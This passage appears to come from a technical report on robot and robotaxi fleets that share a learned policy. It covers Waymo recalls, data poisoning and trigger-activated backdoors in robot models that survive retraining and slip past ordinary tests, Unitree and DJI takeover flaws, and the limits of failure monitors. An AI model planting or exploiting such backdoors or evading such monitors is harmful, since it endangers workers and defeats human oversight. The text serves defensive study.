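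Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events in October and November. The timing of all these events fits a fault that the cars share but that appears only under certain conditions. The two recalls describe 24 cars entering construction zones or closed lanes, and at least 15 of those cases happened on three days: five in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. A freeway closure stays in place for hours, so one Waymo after another can reach it.

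The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, because only those cars could drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations, so the newer one still had the weakness that led to that recall, although the two may share much of their software.

It is unclear whether the June software helped. The fleet grew by about 600 cars between the two recalls and may have driven many more freeway miles, so 11 events in the autumn could be a lower rate per mile than 13 in the spring. The regulator looked at the danger to road crews, and a partial improvement was not enough to address it.

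The filings are weaker evidence about learning, because they don't identify whether a neural network, a hand-written rule or a combination caused any of these faults. Developers commonly use neural networks to recognise construction zones and predict how other vehicles will move, but giving one hazard priority over another could just as easily be a rule that an engineer wrote. The recalls show that faults in shared driving software reach a whole fleet, whether the software was learned or written by hand, but not that pooling data from many cars produced the faults.

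### Cars that stop together

A shared fault can also interrupt service across a fleet, as it did when Waymo paused freeway rides. The cars that made the mistake were near Burlingame, but passengers in Miami and Austin also lost their freeway routes because the cars there had the same weakness. A taxi company with human drivers would probably not keep all of them off freeways because three had ignored some cones.

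Other stoppages start with something outside the car. Paoletto mentions videos of Waymo cars stopping at intersections during a blackout. A blackout turns off many traffic lights at once, so a large part of a city's fleet can face the same unusual situation within minutes. Stopping may be a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can block streets for buses and fire engines.

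Remote staff can make this worse if many cars depend on them at once. Robotaxi companies employ far fewer remote helpers than they have cars, for the same reason that the factory fleets described earlier have few people for many robots. If a city has 800 cars and each needs help once every two hours, they make about seven requests a minute. Thirty helpers who take two minutes per request can handle 15 a minute, so the cars hardly wait.

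If the power fails, all 800 cars stop at dark traffic lights and request help. The same 30 people need 53 minutes to answer every car once. A car that gets across the first intersection may need help again at the next one and go to the back of the queue.

The company could let the cars cross intersections with dead traffic lights on their own, as human drivers do. That would shorten the queue but remove a human check when traffic is most chaotic. Hiring more staff would also help, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

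Robotaxis have to steer and brake with their own computers, because losing a connection at 60 mph would otherwise be very dangerous. A network fault could stop them more directly if they relied on a distant server for each movement, as AgiBot's 96 phone-packing robots did. They can still need the network to reach a remote helper. In June, Waymo's remedy for construction zones included more ways for remote staff to assist a car that had entered one. This helps when one car is stuck, but it also makes the fleet depend on the same people and the same connection in more situations.

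### Recalls beside the crash record

Waymo reports strong crash figures despite its recalls. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company said when it announced the school-bus recall in December 2025 that it had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". That is about 92% fewer. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

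Some outside evidence supports this. In 2024 researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Insurers have good reason to get such numbers right, and claims don't depend on what a company chooses to report to a regulator. But Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it is only partly independent.

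These results are compatible with eight recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, so its crash rate would have been the same without those faults. Conversely, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a crash that belongs in the injury statistics but is not covered by any of the eight recalls. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury and no deaths.

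A comparison with human drivers also depends on how many miles the cars have driven. The California Assembly Transportation Committee reports that Waymo drove 61.5 million miles over a period that began in 2023. American traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average traffic would have caused less than one death over that distance. Even a record without deaths would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less likely to kill someone. Injury crashes are common enough for a much firmer comparison, as long as the human drivers were on similar roads.

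Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board also used human drivers as a benchmark, looking at how often they illegally pass the buses. If Waymo's cars do this less often than people, a child getting off an average bus is safer around them. That average is little reassurance to a district whose buses run the same routes every day, because one software fault can cause the same dangerous pass repeatedly until somebody fixes it.

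The same is true of road crews. They can watch for an occasional driver who ignores the cones, but preparing for a night when every Waymo on the freeway may ignore them is much harder.

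## Tampering with training data, models and updates

The faults in Waymo's recalls were accidents, but an attacker could use the same loop to make a fleet fail, because any change to the shared policy eventually reaches every robot. Security researchers call deliberately altering training data "data poisoning". The attacker might be an outsider who has taken over one robot, or a contractor with access to the training computers.

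| Point in the loop | What an attacker could change | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The twin's measurements | Friction values, object positions, sensor readings | Apparently no case in a robot fleet |
| Uploaded episodes | The movements that the policy learns to copy | Laboratory tests, some on physical arms |
| Success labels | Which attempts count as good examples | Accidental errors only |
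| A downloaded base model | Hidden behaviour that survives further training | Laboratory tests, some on a physical arm |
| Local updates in federated learning | The numbers that a robot sends to the server | Theory and experiments, mostly outside robotics |
| The update channel | The software that a robot installs | Weaknesses in robots on sale |

Someone who altered the test recordings could introduce a wrong friction value into the twin, like the one in the sliding example, and tests in the same twin wouldn't reveal it. In a strict twin, which sends settings back to the robot automatically, false sensor readings could make the real arms loosen their grip without any retraining.

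An attacker who can change success labels can tamper with the training data without altering the recordings. The operators in AgiBot's 96-robot run had little time to double-check labels.

### Behaviour that waits for a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a policy and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The packing robot might pack phones normally for months, then drop every phone that arrives with a yellow sticker on its tray.

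Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested how few altered demonstrations it takes to make a robot ignore its instructions. They trained a physical robot arm on four tasks, such as putting a toy apple in a bowl, with 200 ordinary demonstrations and two altered ones per task. The altered demonstrations taught the arm to put a blue cup on a white plate, whatever the instruction was. When the blue cup was present, the trained arm moved it to the plate in 46 of 80 attempts.

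In a fleet of 96 robots, each robot supplies about 1% of the episodes, roughly the share that Huang and colleagues altered. But they assumed a stronger attacker than someone who controls a single robot, because their attacker could also see the model's parameters and control its training. An older method, GoBA, is closer to what an outsider could do, since it only mixes altered recordings into ordinary training. In simulation, with 1% of the data altered, GoBA made the robot complete the attacker's task in about 13% of triggered attempts, compared with 78% for Huang and colleagues' method. The robot still failed its own task in about 80% of triggered attempts with GoBA, so making a robot fail is apparently much easier than making it do something specific.

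A backdoor can also arrive with a base model. Many developers download a vision-language-action model (VLA) and train it further on their own recordings. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by a blue mug in such a model, then trained the model on clean data as a customer would. Further training changes some parts of a VLA 100 to 1,000 times less than others, and the backdoor survived in the parts that hardly change. Policies without the backdoor did almost equally well with and without the mug, so the mug itself wasn't obstructing the robot.

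| Study | What the attacker controlled | Robot | Unaltered policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1% of demonstrations, and the training | Simulated, four models | 91.2% | 87.4% | 6.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 1% of demonstrations, and the training | Physical arm | 62.5% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The base model before release | Simulated, OpenVLA model | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% |
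| Zhou and colleagues | The base model before release | Physical arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% |

The percentages are success rates on the task the robot was told to do. The last row is the weakest evidence, because even the unaltered policy failed in about 70% of attempts.

Ordinary tests would probably miss these backdoors. Without the trigger, Huang and colleagues' backdoored arm succeeded in 48 of 80 attempts, two fewer than the unaltered one. To detect a real difference of that size reliably, a tester would need about 6,000 attempts with each policy, and still wouldn't know what the trigger was. Testers also can't try every possible trigger. In *State Backdoor* (2026), which altered 10% of the recordings, the trigger is the state of the robot's own arm, while in *AttackVLA* (2025) it is an object together with a phrase in the instruction.

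Further training on clean data removes some backdoors but not others. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, policies with an older kind of backdoor recovered to about 62% success with the trigger present. After 5,000 steps of clean training, a simulated robot with the backdoor that Huang and colleagues built still completed the attacker's task in 73.4% of triggered attempts, down from 86.4%.

A backdoor also lets the attacker choose when the robots fail, for example by printing the trigger on a new batch of cartons.

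### Limiting the influence of one robot

In federated averaging, a compromised robot can send the server any parameter change. Suppose seven packing robots have equal amounts of data, and six of them send changes of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 for one parameter. The result depends on the seventh robot's change and on how the server combines all seven.

| The seventh robot | Its change | Average | Median | Trimmed mean |
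|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works at an ordinary bench | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Is under an attacker's control | 5.00 | 0.757 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Works honestly at an unusual bench | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.054 |

The attacker's update makes the average about 15 times as large, but it leaves the median, the middle value, where it was. The trimmed mean drops the same number of values at each end and averages the rest:

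trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) · m)

Here m is the number of robots and β is the share of values the server drops at each end, in this case one in seven. The server repeats the calculation for every parameter. Researchers call such methods robust aggregation.

The last row shows the drawback of the median and the trimmed mean, which give the same results for the seventh robot as for the attacker. That robot may be the only one that packs transparent phone cases, so its change could be what the shared policy lacks. A developer who uses these methods gains protection but loses rare experience, which is one of the main reasons to pool data from many sites.

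*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a general form of this limit. It counts a combining rule as robust if

‖result − honest average‖² ≤ κ · (mean squared distance of the honest updates from their average)

where a smaller κ means a better rule. If the honest robots all send nearly the same update, an attacker can hardly move the result. The more their sites differ, the more room the attacker has. The paper's remedy is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before combining them, which brings the honest updates closer together. In the example, the median after this step would still be 0.05, so the transparent cases would still have no effect.

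A larger fleet does not solve the problem if the attacker controls the same share of it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) takes its name from a puzzle about generals, some of whom are traitors. It shows that with the trimmed mean, the error is roughly proportional to

α / √n + 1 / √(n · m)

where α is the share of compromised machines, n is the number of examples on each and m is the number of machines. With 600 examples per robot and 5% of the robots compromised, the first term is about 0.0020. The second term is 0.0029 for 200 robots and 0.0003 for 20,000. Growing the fleet therefore removes most of the ordinary statistical error but none of the error due to the attacker. The result also assumes that the honest machines draw their data from the same source, which robots in different factories do not.

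Median and trimmed mean are fast and work well for models with few parameters. However, *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that they scale less well than they could as the number of parameters grows, and a VLA has billions. The server also has to see individual updates to rank them, but secure aggregation hides those updates.

Most known robot fleets pool recordings, so there are no updates to rank. Their developers could instead cap the share of training examples that comes from any one robot, or retrain without a suspicious robot's data and compare the two policies. Like the median, a cap limits the influence of robots with unusual but useful experience.

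None of these methods works once the attacker controls enough robots. If four of the seven send 5.00, the median is 5.00. Robots with the same software usually have the same security holes, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over many.

### Weaknesses in robots on sale

The backdoor results all come from laboratories, and there seems to be no public report of anyone poisoning the training data of a working robot fleet. But security researchers have taken control of robots that anyone can buy.

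On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that could let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control of robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. The flaw is in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robots' Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists as affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. They share the flaw because they share firmware, the basic software on the machine. All Unitree models use firmware from the same codebase, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

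The researchers said an infected robot could find others nearby and infect them "without user intervention". Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so it didn't test how far an infection would spread. Makris also warned that an attacker could block a robot's firmware updates without its owner noticing. The maker then couldn't repair the robot with an over-the-air update.

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from the security group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that the company also said its robots work offline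 by default and connect to the internet only if the user allows it. Working offline offers little protection against an attack over Bluetooth. On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not fixed the flaw.

Unitree handled a later case better. Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range. The attack worked partly because Unitree's cloud service would unlock a robot's secret key for any logged-in account without checking who owned the robot. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Unitree added that check by early August 2026 and paid him $5,000. The faults in the robot itself are harder to fix, and *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that nobody had verified a corrected firmware version.

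Laflamme showed that one G1 robot could attack another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room. He also warned that an attacker could disable the robot's collision detection, which matters because it weighs about 40 kilograms, or replace its onboard AI models. An attacker with that much control would not need to poison training data.

A weakness in DJI's servers let Sammy Azdoufal see into thousands of homes through their Romo robot vacuums. His software collected over 100,000 messages from the machines in nine minutes, DroneXL reports. DJI encrypted the connection, but encryption only keeps outsiders from reading messages in transit, and Azdoufal had a valid login.

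DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the flaw itself in late January 2026, before two researchers reported it, and saw no evidence of misuse. But shortly before Azdoufal showed a journalist that thousands of vacuums were still reporting to him, a DJI spokesperson had told The Verge that the problem was fixed. The first patch hadn't reached all of DJI's servers. DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his discoveries, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026). The Romo holds three security certifications, so certifying a robot evidently doesn't guarantee that the servers behind it are safe.

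Researchers found both the Unitree and DJI flaws before any known harm. But in an older case, according to Pandaily, Unitree said hackers had obtained the management keys for an outside cloud service used by its discontinued Go1 robot, tampered with data and gained control. Similar flaws keep appearing elsewhere. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 2026) described Shark robot vacuums that could command one another.

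### Signatures, records and access rights

A digital signature lets a robot check that an update comes from its maker. The maker's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the update file and signs it with a private key. The robot recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one parameter of the policy, the fingerprints differ and the robot should refuse the file.

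Encryption alone doesn't protect robots from false updates. A robot has to hold the key that decrypts its updates, so someone who takes a robot apart may find the key and use it to produce a false update. Stealing the public key in a signature scheme doesn't allow this, because that key can only check signatures. In February 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* reported that outsiders could alter Unitree's encrypted firmware updates and the robots would still accept them as genuine. The problem appeared to affect every model the company then sold. At that time, there was no publicly documented way to install a false update on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

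A robot may also need new cryptography during its life. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that large American technology companies urged a move to stronger encryption in December 2026, after AI laboratories found new weaknesses. A robot that will work for ten years should therefore be able to switch to a new signature method, and the switch has to be secure.

A signature proves where a file came from, but it doesn't prove that the policy inside is safe. If a developer trains a policy on poisoned recordings and signs it, every robot will accept it. Developers also need data provenance, a record of where each recording, label and base model came from and who has changed it since. For an episode, the record could include the robot, the time, the policy version and the person who marked the episode as a success.

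Suppose engineers discover in April that someone controlled robot 57 from 3 to 9 March. With good records, they can delete the robot's episodes from that week, find every policy that learned from them, and retrain each one from its last version before 3 March. They need to retrain because the deleted episodes still influence the policy's parameters. Without these records, the engineers might have to discard a month of data from the whole fleet.

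Separate access rights limit the damage from one stolen login. A robot's login should let it upload its own episodes and download signed policies, but not view another robot's camera or change its labels. That restriction would have kept Azdoufal's login from reaching anyone else's vacuum. The people who label episodes don't need permission to release a policy, and the software that trains the policy doesn't need the signing key. These limits slow work down, particularly in a small company where the same few engineers do all of these jobs.

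A compromised robot can send false recordings under its own valid identity, and an uncompromised robot can record a scene that someone has staged for it. The signatures and access rights would be valid in both cases, so the developer would have to catch the problem by testing the new policy trained on the recordings.

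## Testing, releasing and reversing a fleet update

Developers still have to test a policy before they sign it. Suppose the maker of the packing robot has 1,000 units at work and has just retrained their shared policy. It should release the new version in stages, each with its own reasons to stop. The robot numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | Where the new policy runs | What should stop it |
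|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | In the twin and on test benches | It repeatedly fails in a situation that the old policy handled, or hits a dummy once |
| Trials on held-out robots | On robots that supplied no training data | The true success rate could still be below the agreed minimum |
| Silent running | On 100 working robots, without moving them | It proposes a dangerous movement, or reviewers prefer the old policy's choices |
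| First release | On 10 robots at different kinds of site | One dangerous event, or more failures than on similar robots with the old policy |
| Wider release | On 100 robots, then 500 | The same, or more calls for help than staff can answer |
| Whole fleet | On all 1,000 robots | Several robots fail in the same way within a short time |

### Looking for what the update broke

Regression tests check that a new version can still do what earlier versions did. Engineers keep a library of test situations, such as a tangled cable or a box with a bent lid, and add one whenever they fix a failure. They need these tests because retraining can make a policy worse, as it did for two AgiBot tasks when only eight robots supplied the data.

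A learned policy doesn't always produce the same result in the same situation, which makes it harder to compare the old and new policies. Suppose both succeed 98% of the time in each of 1,000 situations. If engineers run each policy once per situation, the new policy will fail by chance in about 20 situations where the old one succeeded. Engineers can check for these false alarms by running the new policy ten more times in each of those situations. A policy with a true success rate of 98% has less than a 2% chance of failing two or more of the ten runs, so ignoring situations with fewer than two failures removes nearly all of the false alarms.

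Engineers can do some of this testing in simulation. Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, runs the same policy in a second simulator to expose faults before release, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*. Whichever simulator they use, engineers should test the compressed file that the robots will download.

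Trials on held-out robots come next. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used two held-out robots because robots of the same model still differ in hardware and calibration. Two are enough to show that a policy works on robots other than those that trained it, but they reveal little about the variation across a fleet. If one gripper in ten had a quirk that the new policy handled badly, a test on two robots would have an 81% chance of missing it. With 20 robots, that chance would drop to 12%.

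### What a trial can prove

The uncertainty in AgiBot's 98.3% success rate at phone packing, from 120 attempts, comes from the Wilson interval, a range of true success rates that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 94.1% to 99.5%, so at 9,834 episodes a day the policy could fail between 45 and 580 times a day. A factory could probably tolerate 45 spoiled boxes, but 580 might take several people to deal with.

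Small trials also can't reliably distinguish two good policies. If an update lowered the true success rate from 98% to 96%, the robots would fail on twice as many boxes. Engineers would need about 1,100 attempts with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

For rare failures, a simpler calculation is useful. If a policy fails with probability q, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect trial:

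(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Suppose 50 robots each do 100 tasks a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts needed without a failure | Time with 50 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 600 days |

If one attempt fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need some 47,000 attempts to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. If they change the policy to fix that failure, strictly speaking, the count starts again, because the earlier attempts tested a different policy. A company that updates its robots every week could spend most of each week collecting this evidence and then replace the policy as soon as it had finished.

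The formula is also valid only if the attempts are a fair sample of the work ahead. Suppose ten of the 1,000 robots pack transparent phone cases, and the new policy always fails on those. If the engineers choose their 50 trial robots at random, they have about a 60% chance of choosing none of the ten. They could then record 30,000 attempts without a failure, release the update, and get 1,000 failures a day from those ten robots.

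More attempts at the same benches wouldn't help with a fault that depends on the site, because each bench counts as only one observation. With 50 benches, up to 3/50, or 6%, of sites could still have the problem. To get that below 1%, the engineers would need about 300 different sites. The timing of a trial also matters, because a robotaxi company that tested an update in July would meet very few school buses.

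### Running silently, then on a few robots

In silent running, which developers of self-driving cars often call shadow mode, the new policy receives the same camera images as the old one and calculates what it would do, but the old policy still controls the robot. Engineers then examine the moments when the two disagree. If the policies disagreed in 0.5% of 9,834 daily episodes, engineers would have about 49 recordings to review each day.

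Silent running is a safe way to try a new policy at many sites. It might have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, since the new software would have proposed driving past buses while the old software waited. It is weaker for tasks such as closing a lid. The new policy's movements are never carried out, so it gets no feedback on whether they would make the lid slip, and the camera images depend on the old policy's movements instead. Silent running also needs enough computing power for two large networks, which is easier to provide when the policies run on cloud servers, as AgiBot's did, than when each robot has only a small onboard computer.

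The new policy must eventually run on real arms at customers' benches, and a staged rollout limits the harm if the policy is faulty. Suppose a fault jams an arm once per 1,000 robot-hours, and engineers need ten hours after the first jam to recognise the fault and stop the update. If all 1,000 robots had the new version, engineers would expect about 11 jams. If only ten robots had it, they would expect about one, but it would take about four days of continuous work to appear.

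Rarer faults can easily pass through the first stage, so the later stages need monitoring too. Ten robots working around the clock for a week log 1,680 robot-hours, which gives them less than a 2% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 100,000 robot-hours.

Which robots get the update first matters as much as how many. A company will learn more from a group that includes every kind of site, especially the difficult ones, than from a friendly customer with tidy benches, where it may prefer to start. It should also compare the updated robots with similar ones still running the old policy. If a supplier changes the cardboard during the test, both groups will fail more often, and the engineers won't blame the update.

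When an update fixes a dangerous fault, a slow release leaves some robots operating with that fault for longer. Waymo's school-bus correction took 12 days to reach every car, and the cars waiting for it could still pass buses illegally. It is usually better to restrict the whole fleet at once and release the repair in stages. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars away from roads that might flood while it worked on new software.

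### Monitors that call for help

Even a well-tested policy will sometimes fail, so developers have built monitors that try to predict trouble and call a person. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Sirius-Fleet, an early monitor for robots that share a policy, on 12 simulated and 10 real tasks (*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*).

Sirius-Fleet uses a world model to predict several ways the next few moments might unfold. One detector checks these predictions for signs like those that came just before past human interventions. Another measures how far the predicted scene is from anything in the fleet's recordings. If either detector finds a problem, the system asks a person to watch and decide whether to take over.

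On the real tasks, the policy's success rate without help rose from 25.0% in the first round of deployment to 71.5% in the third. With the monitor and human help, the robots succeeded in 96.3% of attempts in the third round. The tests involved five operators, one type of robot arm, and slow tasks that a person could easily correct by remote control. A person called to the screen would probably not have time to stop an arm that is already swinging towards someone.

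Sirius-Fleet also becomes more tolerant of unfamiliar scenes as people intervene less often, which saves them time. But a tolerant setting reflects how well the old policy worked, so an update could make it unsafe. Engineers could return to a stricter setting after every release and relax it only once the new policy has also worked well.

A newer monitor, VLA-TuG, predicts failures from the internal activity of a vision-language-action (VLA) model while it controls the robot. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the monitor on recordings of the parts of failed runs that came before the mistake, so that it would learn the warning signs rather than the aftermath. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, and adds about 0.1 milliseconds to each decision on a graphics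 processor.

VLA-TuG raises an alarm when its failure score crosses a threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues chose the threshold to limit both false alarms and failures without a timely warning. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the false-alarm limit, no threshold could meet both requirements, so the method returned none. This lets a developer know before release that the monitor isn't good enough.

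When it did give a threshold, both limits held in every run on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of those runs and the missed-warning limit in 57–90%, again depending on the target. The guarantee is therefore weaker in new situations, where a fleet most needs warnings.

Good policies create another difficulty. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

P(failure | alarm) = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

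where π is the share of attempts that fail, T is the share of failures that cause an alarm, and F is the share of successful attempts that cause a false one. Suppose T is 70% and F is 20%. If half of all attempts fail, 78% of alarms are genuine. If only 1.7% fail, as in AgiBot's phone-packing trials, the figure is about 6%. In a day of 9,834 episodes, staff would answer roughly 2,050 calls, of which about 117 would be real. People who find nothing wrong 94% of the time may soon stop looking carefully.

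Monitors of this kind also have to be retrained when the policy is updated, because the update changes the internal activity they read. Podolinsky and colleagues could train theirs in 6.8 seconds, but training requires examples of failure. At a failure rate of 1.7%, a new policy would need almost 6,000 attempts to produce 100 failures.

The probes described in *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) also read a VLA's internal activity, and they detected failures at least as well as monitors that use a separate vision-language model. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines unusual internal activity with disagreement between successive movement plans. It can miss a robot that confidently ignores its instruction, because that behaviour doesn't look inconsistent. Its developers warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

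### Limits that the policy cannot override

Safeguards for people near a robot have to work even when the policy and its monitor are both wrong. A separate safety controller can cap the arm's speed and force, keep the robot inside a permitted area, and stop it when someone comes too close. The controller checks each movement after the policy chooses it, and a policy update cannot change the controller's settings.

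The speed limit also determines how much space people need. International standards for robots that work near people use a calculation like this one:

distance = v(person) · (t(react) + t(stop)) + v(robot) · t(react) + braking distance + margin

Suppose a worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second and the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre a second. The sensors take 0.1 seconds to react, the arm needs another 0.4 seconds and 20 centimetres to stop, and the margin for measurement errors is 10 centimetres. The arm must start to react when the worker is 1.2 metres away.

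Now suppose an update teaches the policy to move the arm twice as fast because this packs more phones. With the same brakes, the arm needs 0.8 seconds and 80 centimetres to stop, so the sensors must trigger at about 2.5 metres. If they still trigger at 1.2 metres, the update has made the bench dangerous despite its excellent success rate. A fixed speed cap in the safety controller prevents this.

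Safety engineers grade safety functions by how often they are likely to fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Proving that by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or 125 days for 1,000 robots working around the clock. Engineers instead calculate a function's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, use two channels that check each other, and test what happens when one channel fails. They have no comparable way to analyse a neural network with billions of parameters.

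### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually stop safely if the controller cuts its power. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors keep their power until they have brought the machine to a controlled halt. The difference is critical for a walking humanoid, which falls when its motors lose power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

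Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that early versions of the company's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed.

Agility responded by putting a safety controller on board that can step in if the main computer has a software fault or makes a bad decision. The company also added a category 1 stop for lost connections and a hand-held control for people on site. It still didn't consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so its deployed robots work behind physical barriers.

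In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a successor designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot should keep a safe distance from people without barriers and is due to ship in 2027. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility has teamed up with FORT Robotics to protect whole fleets. FORT's equipment includes systems that warn robots of things their own sensors can't detect, and a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot. The Robot Report's *FORT and NVIDIA launch AI-driven Outside-In Safety blueprint* (2026) describes a similar use of fixed sensors in a building to control how robots behave.

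Agility is candid about earlier weaknesses, but it is describing its own products and gives no injury or failure rates. The new design also makes independence harder to achieve. Digit 5 detects people with AI running on an onboard NVIDIA computer, so if that detector is a learned model, every robot could have the same blind spot in detecting people. Fixed sensors help only if they don't share that blind spot. Agility says it wants to measure how often AI safety functions fail and to monitor deployed models for declining performance, both of which would be necessary for a learned detector.

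Other humanoid makers may have more work to do. According to Tech Briefs, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, told an industry conference that the sector lacked even a basic emergency-stop button. Formal rules are also incomplete. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reported that standards exist for stationary robots but not for robots that balance. Agility is helping to write one for balancing robots.

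### Stopping the whole fleet

A company that discovers a dangerous fault in a shared policy may want to stop every robot at once, but stopping many kinds of robots creates new dangers. Humanoids could fall or drop what they are carrying, delivery robots could block a fire exit, and robotaxis could stop in traffic.

A single fault seldom justifies stopping the whole fleet. The developers of AgiBot's 96-robot system calculated that if every fault event in their one-day run had stopped all the robots for ten minutes, the fleet would have completed 74% as many episodes as it did.

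A cluster of similar faults is a better reason to pause an update. Suppose 1,000 robots average one serious fault a day between them, and the faults are independent. Three would occur within an hour of each other only about once every three years. An automatic pause after three similar faults in an hour would cause few false alarms, but it would react too late to a fault that can kill someone the first time.

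During the pause, the robot needs a safe fallback, a simple behaviour it can switch to when its policy may be unreliable. A packing arm can hold still. A humanoid may have to put down its load and lower itself to the floor, and a car should leave the traffic lane if it can. The robot has to do this with its own sensors and battery, because the network may be part of the problem. Developers need to write or train the fallback separately, so that it doesn't use the suspect policy, and test it again after every hardware change.

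Sometimes the company can withdraw one ability and leave the rest. When Waymo stopped freeway driving, its cars continued to carry passengers on other roads. The packing robots could stop handling glass phone cases and continue handling plastic ones. If a full stop is unavoidable, the company can let robots finish their current movement and halt in small groups, so staff can clear any that block a path.

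A remote command that stops 1,000 robots is also attractive to an attacker. The company could require two people to approve it, which takes longer but makes misuse harder. Anyone beside a robot should still be able to stop that robot immediately.

### Going back to the old policy

If an update turns out badly, the company can return the robots to the previous version in what engineers call a rollback. A rollback is fastest when each robot keeps the old policy in storage, so it doesn't need to download it. Each robot should switch at a safe moment, such as the end of an episode, and the monitor has to return to its old settings too.

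Reversing an update also brings back any faults it had fixed. Suppose the old policy spoils one box in 100, while the new one spoils one in 500 but has pinched two workers' fingers in its first week. Going back is clearly right, even though it spoils eight more boxes per 1,000. The choice is harder when the old fault is also dangerous. If Waymo's school-bus correction had caused a serious new problem, going back to the previous version would have sent cars past school buses again. The last version without that fault was older than the August 2025 release, so a company may need to keep several earlier versions.

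Conditions may also have changed since the old policy last ran. The factory might have started packing a new phone, or a firmware update might have changed the camera's colours. Engineers can check whether the old policy still works by running it through the current regression tests before they release the new policy. If neither version is safe, they have to restrict the robots' work or stop them until a repair is ready.

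Rollback can weaken security as well. An old version with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could try to reinstall it. Robots should therefore normally refuse older files. When the company needs to restore an old policy, it can sign it again under a new version number. It should also keep the policy separate from the rest of the robot's software, so that reversing a bad grasping update doesn't also remove a security fix.

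Testing, releasing and reversing an update all depend on knowing what each robot was running at a particular time. A version record should identify the policy file, other software, calibration, monitor threshold and safety settings, as well as the test results and the person who approved the release. The AgiBot system attaches the policy version to every set of movements it sends to a robot, so engineers can trace a movement to the version that produced it even when the fleet is running several versions.

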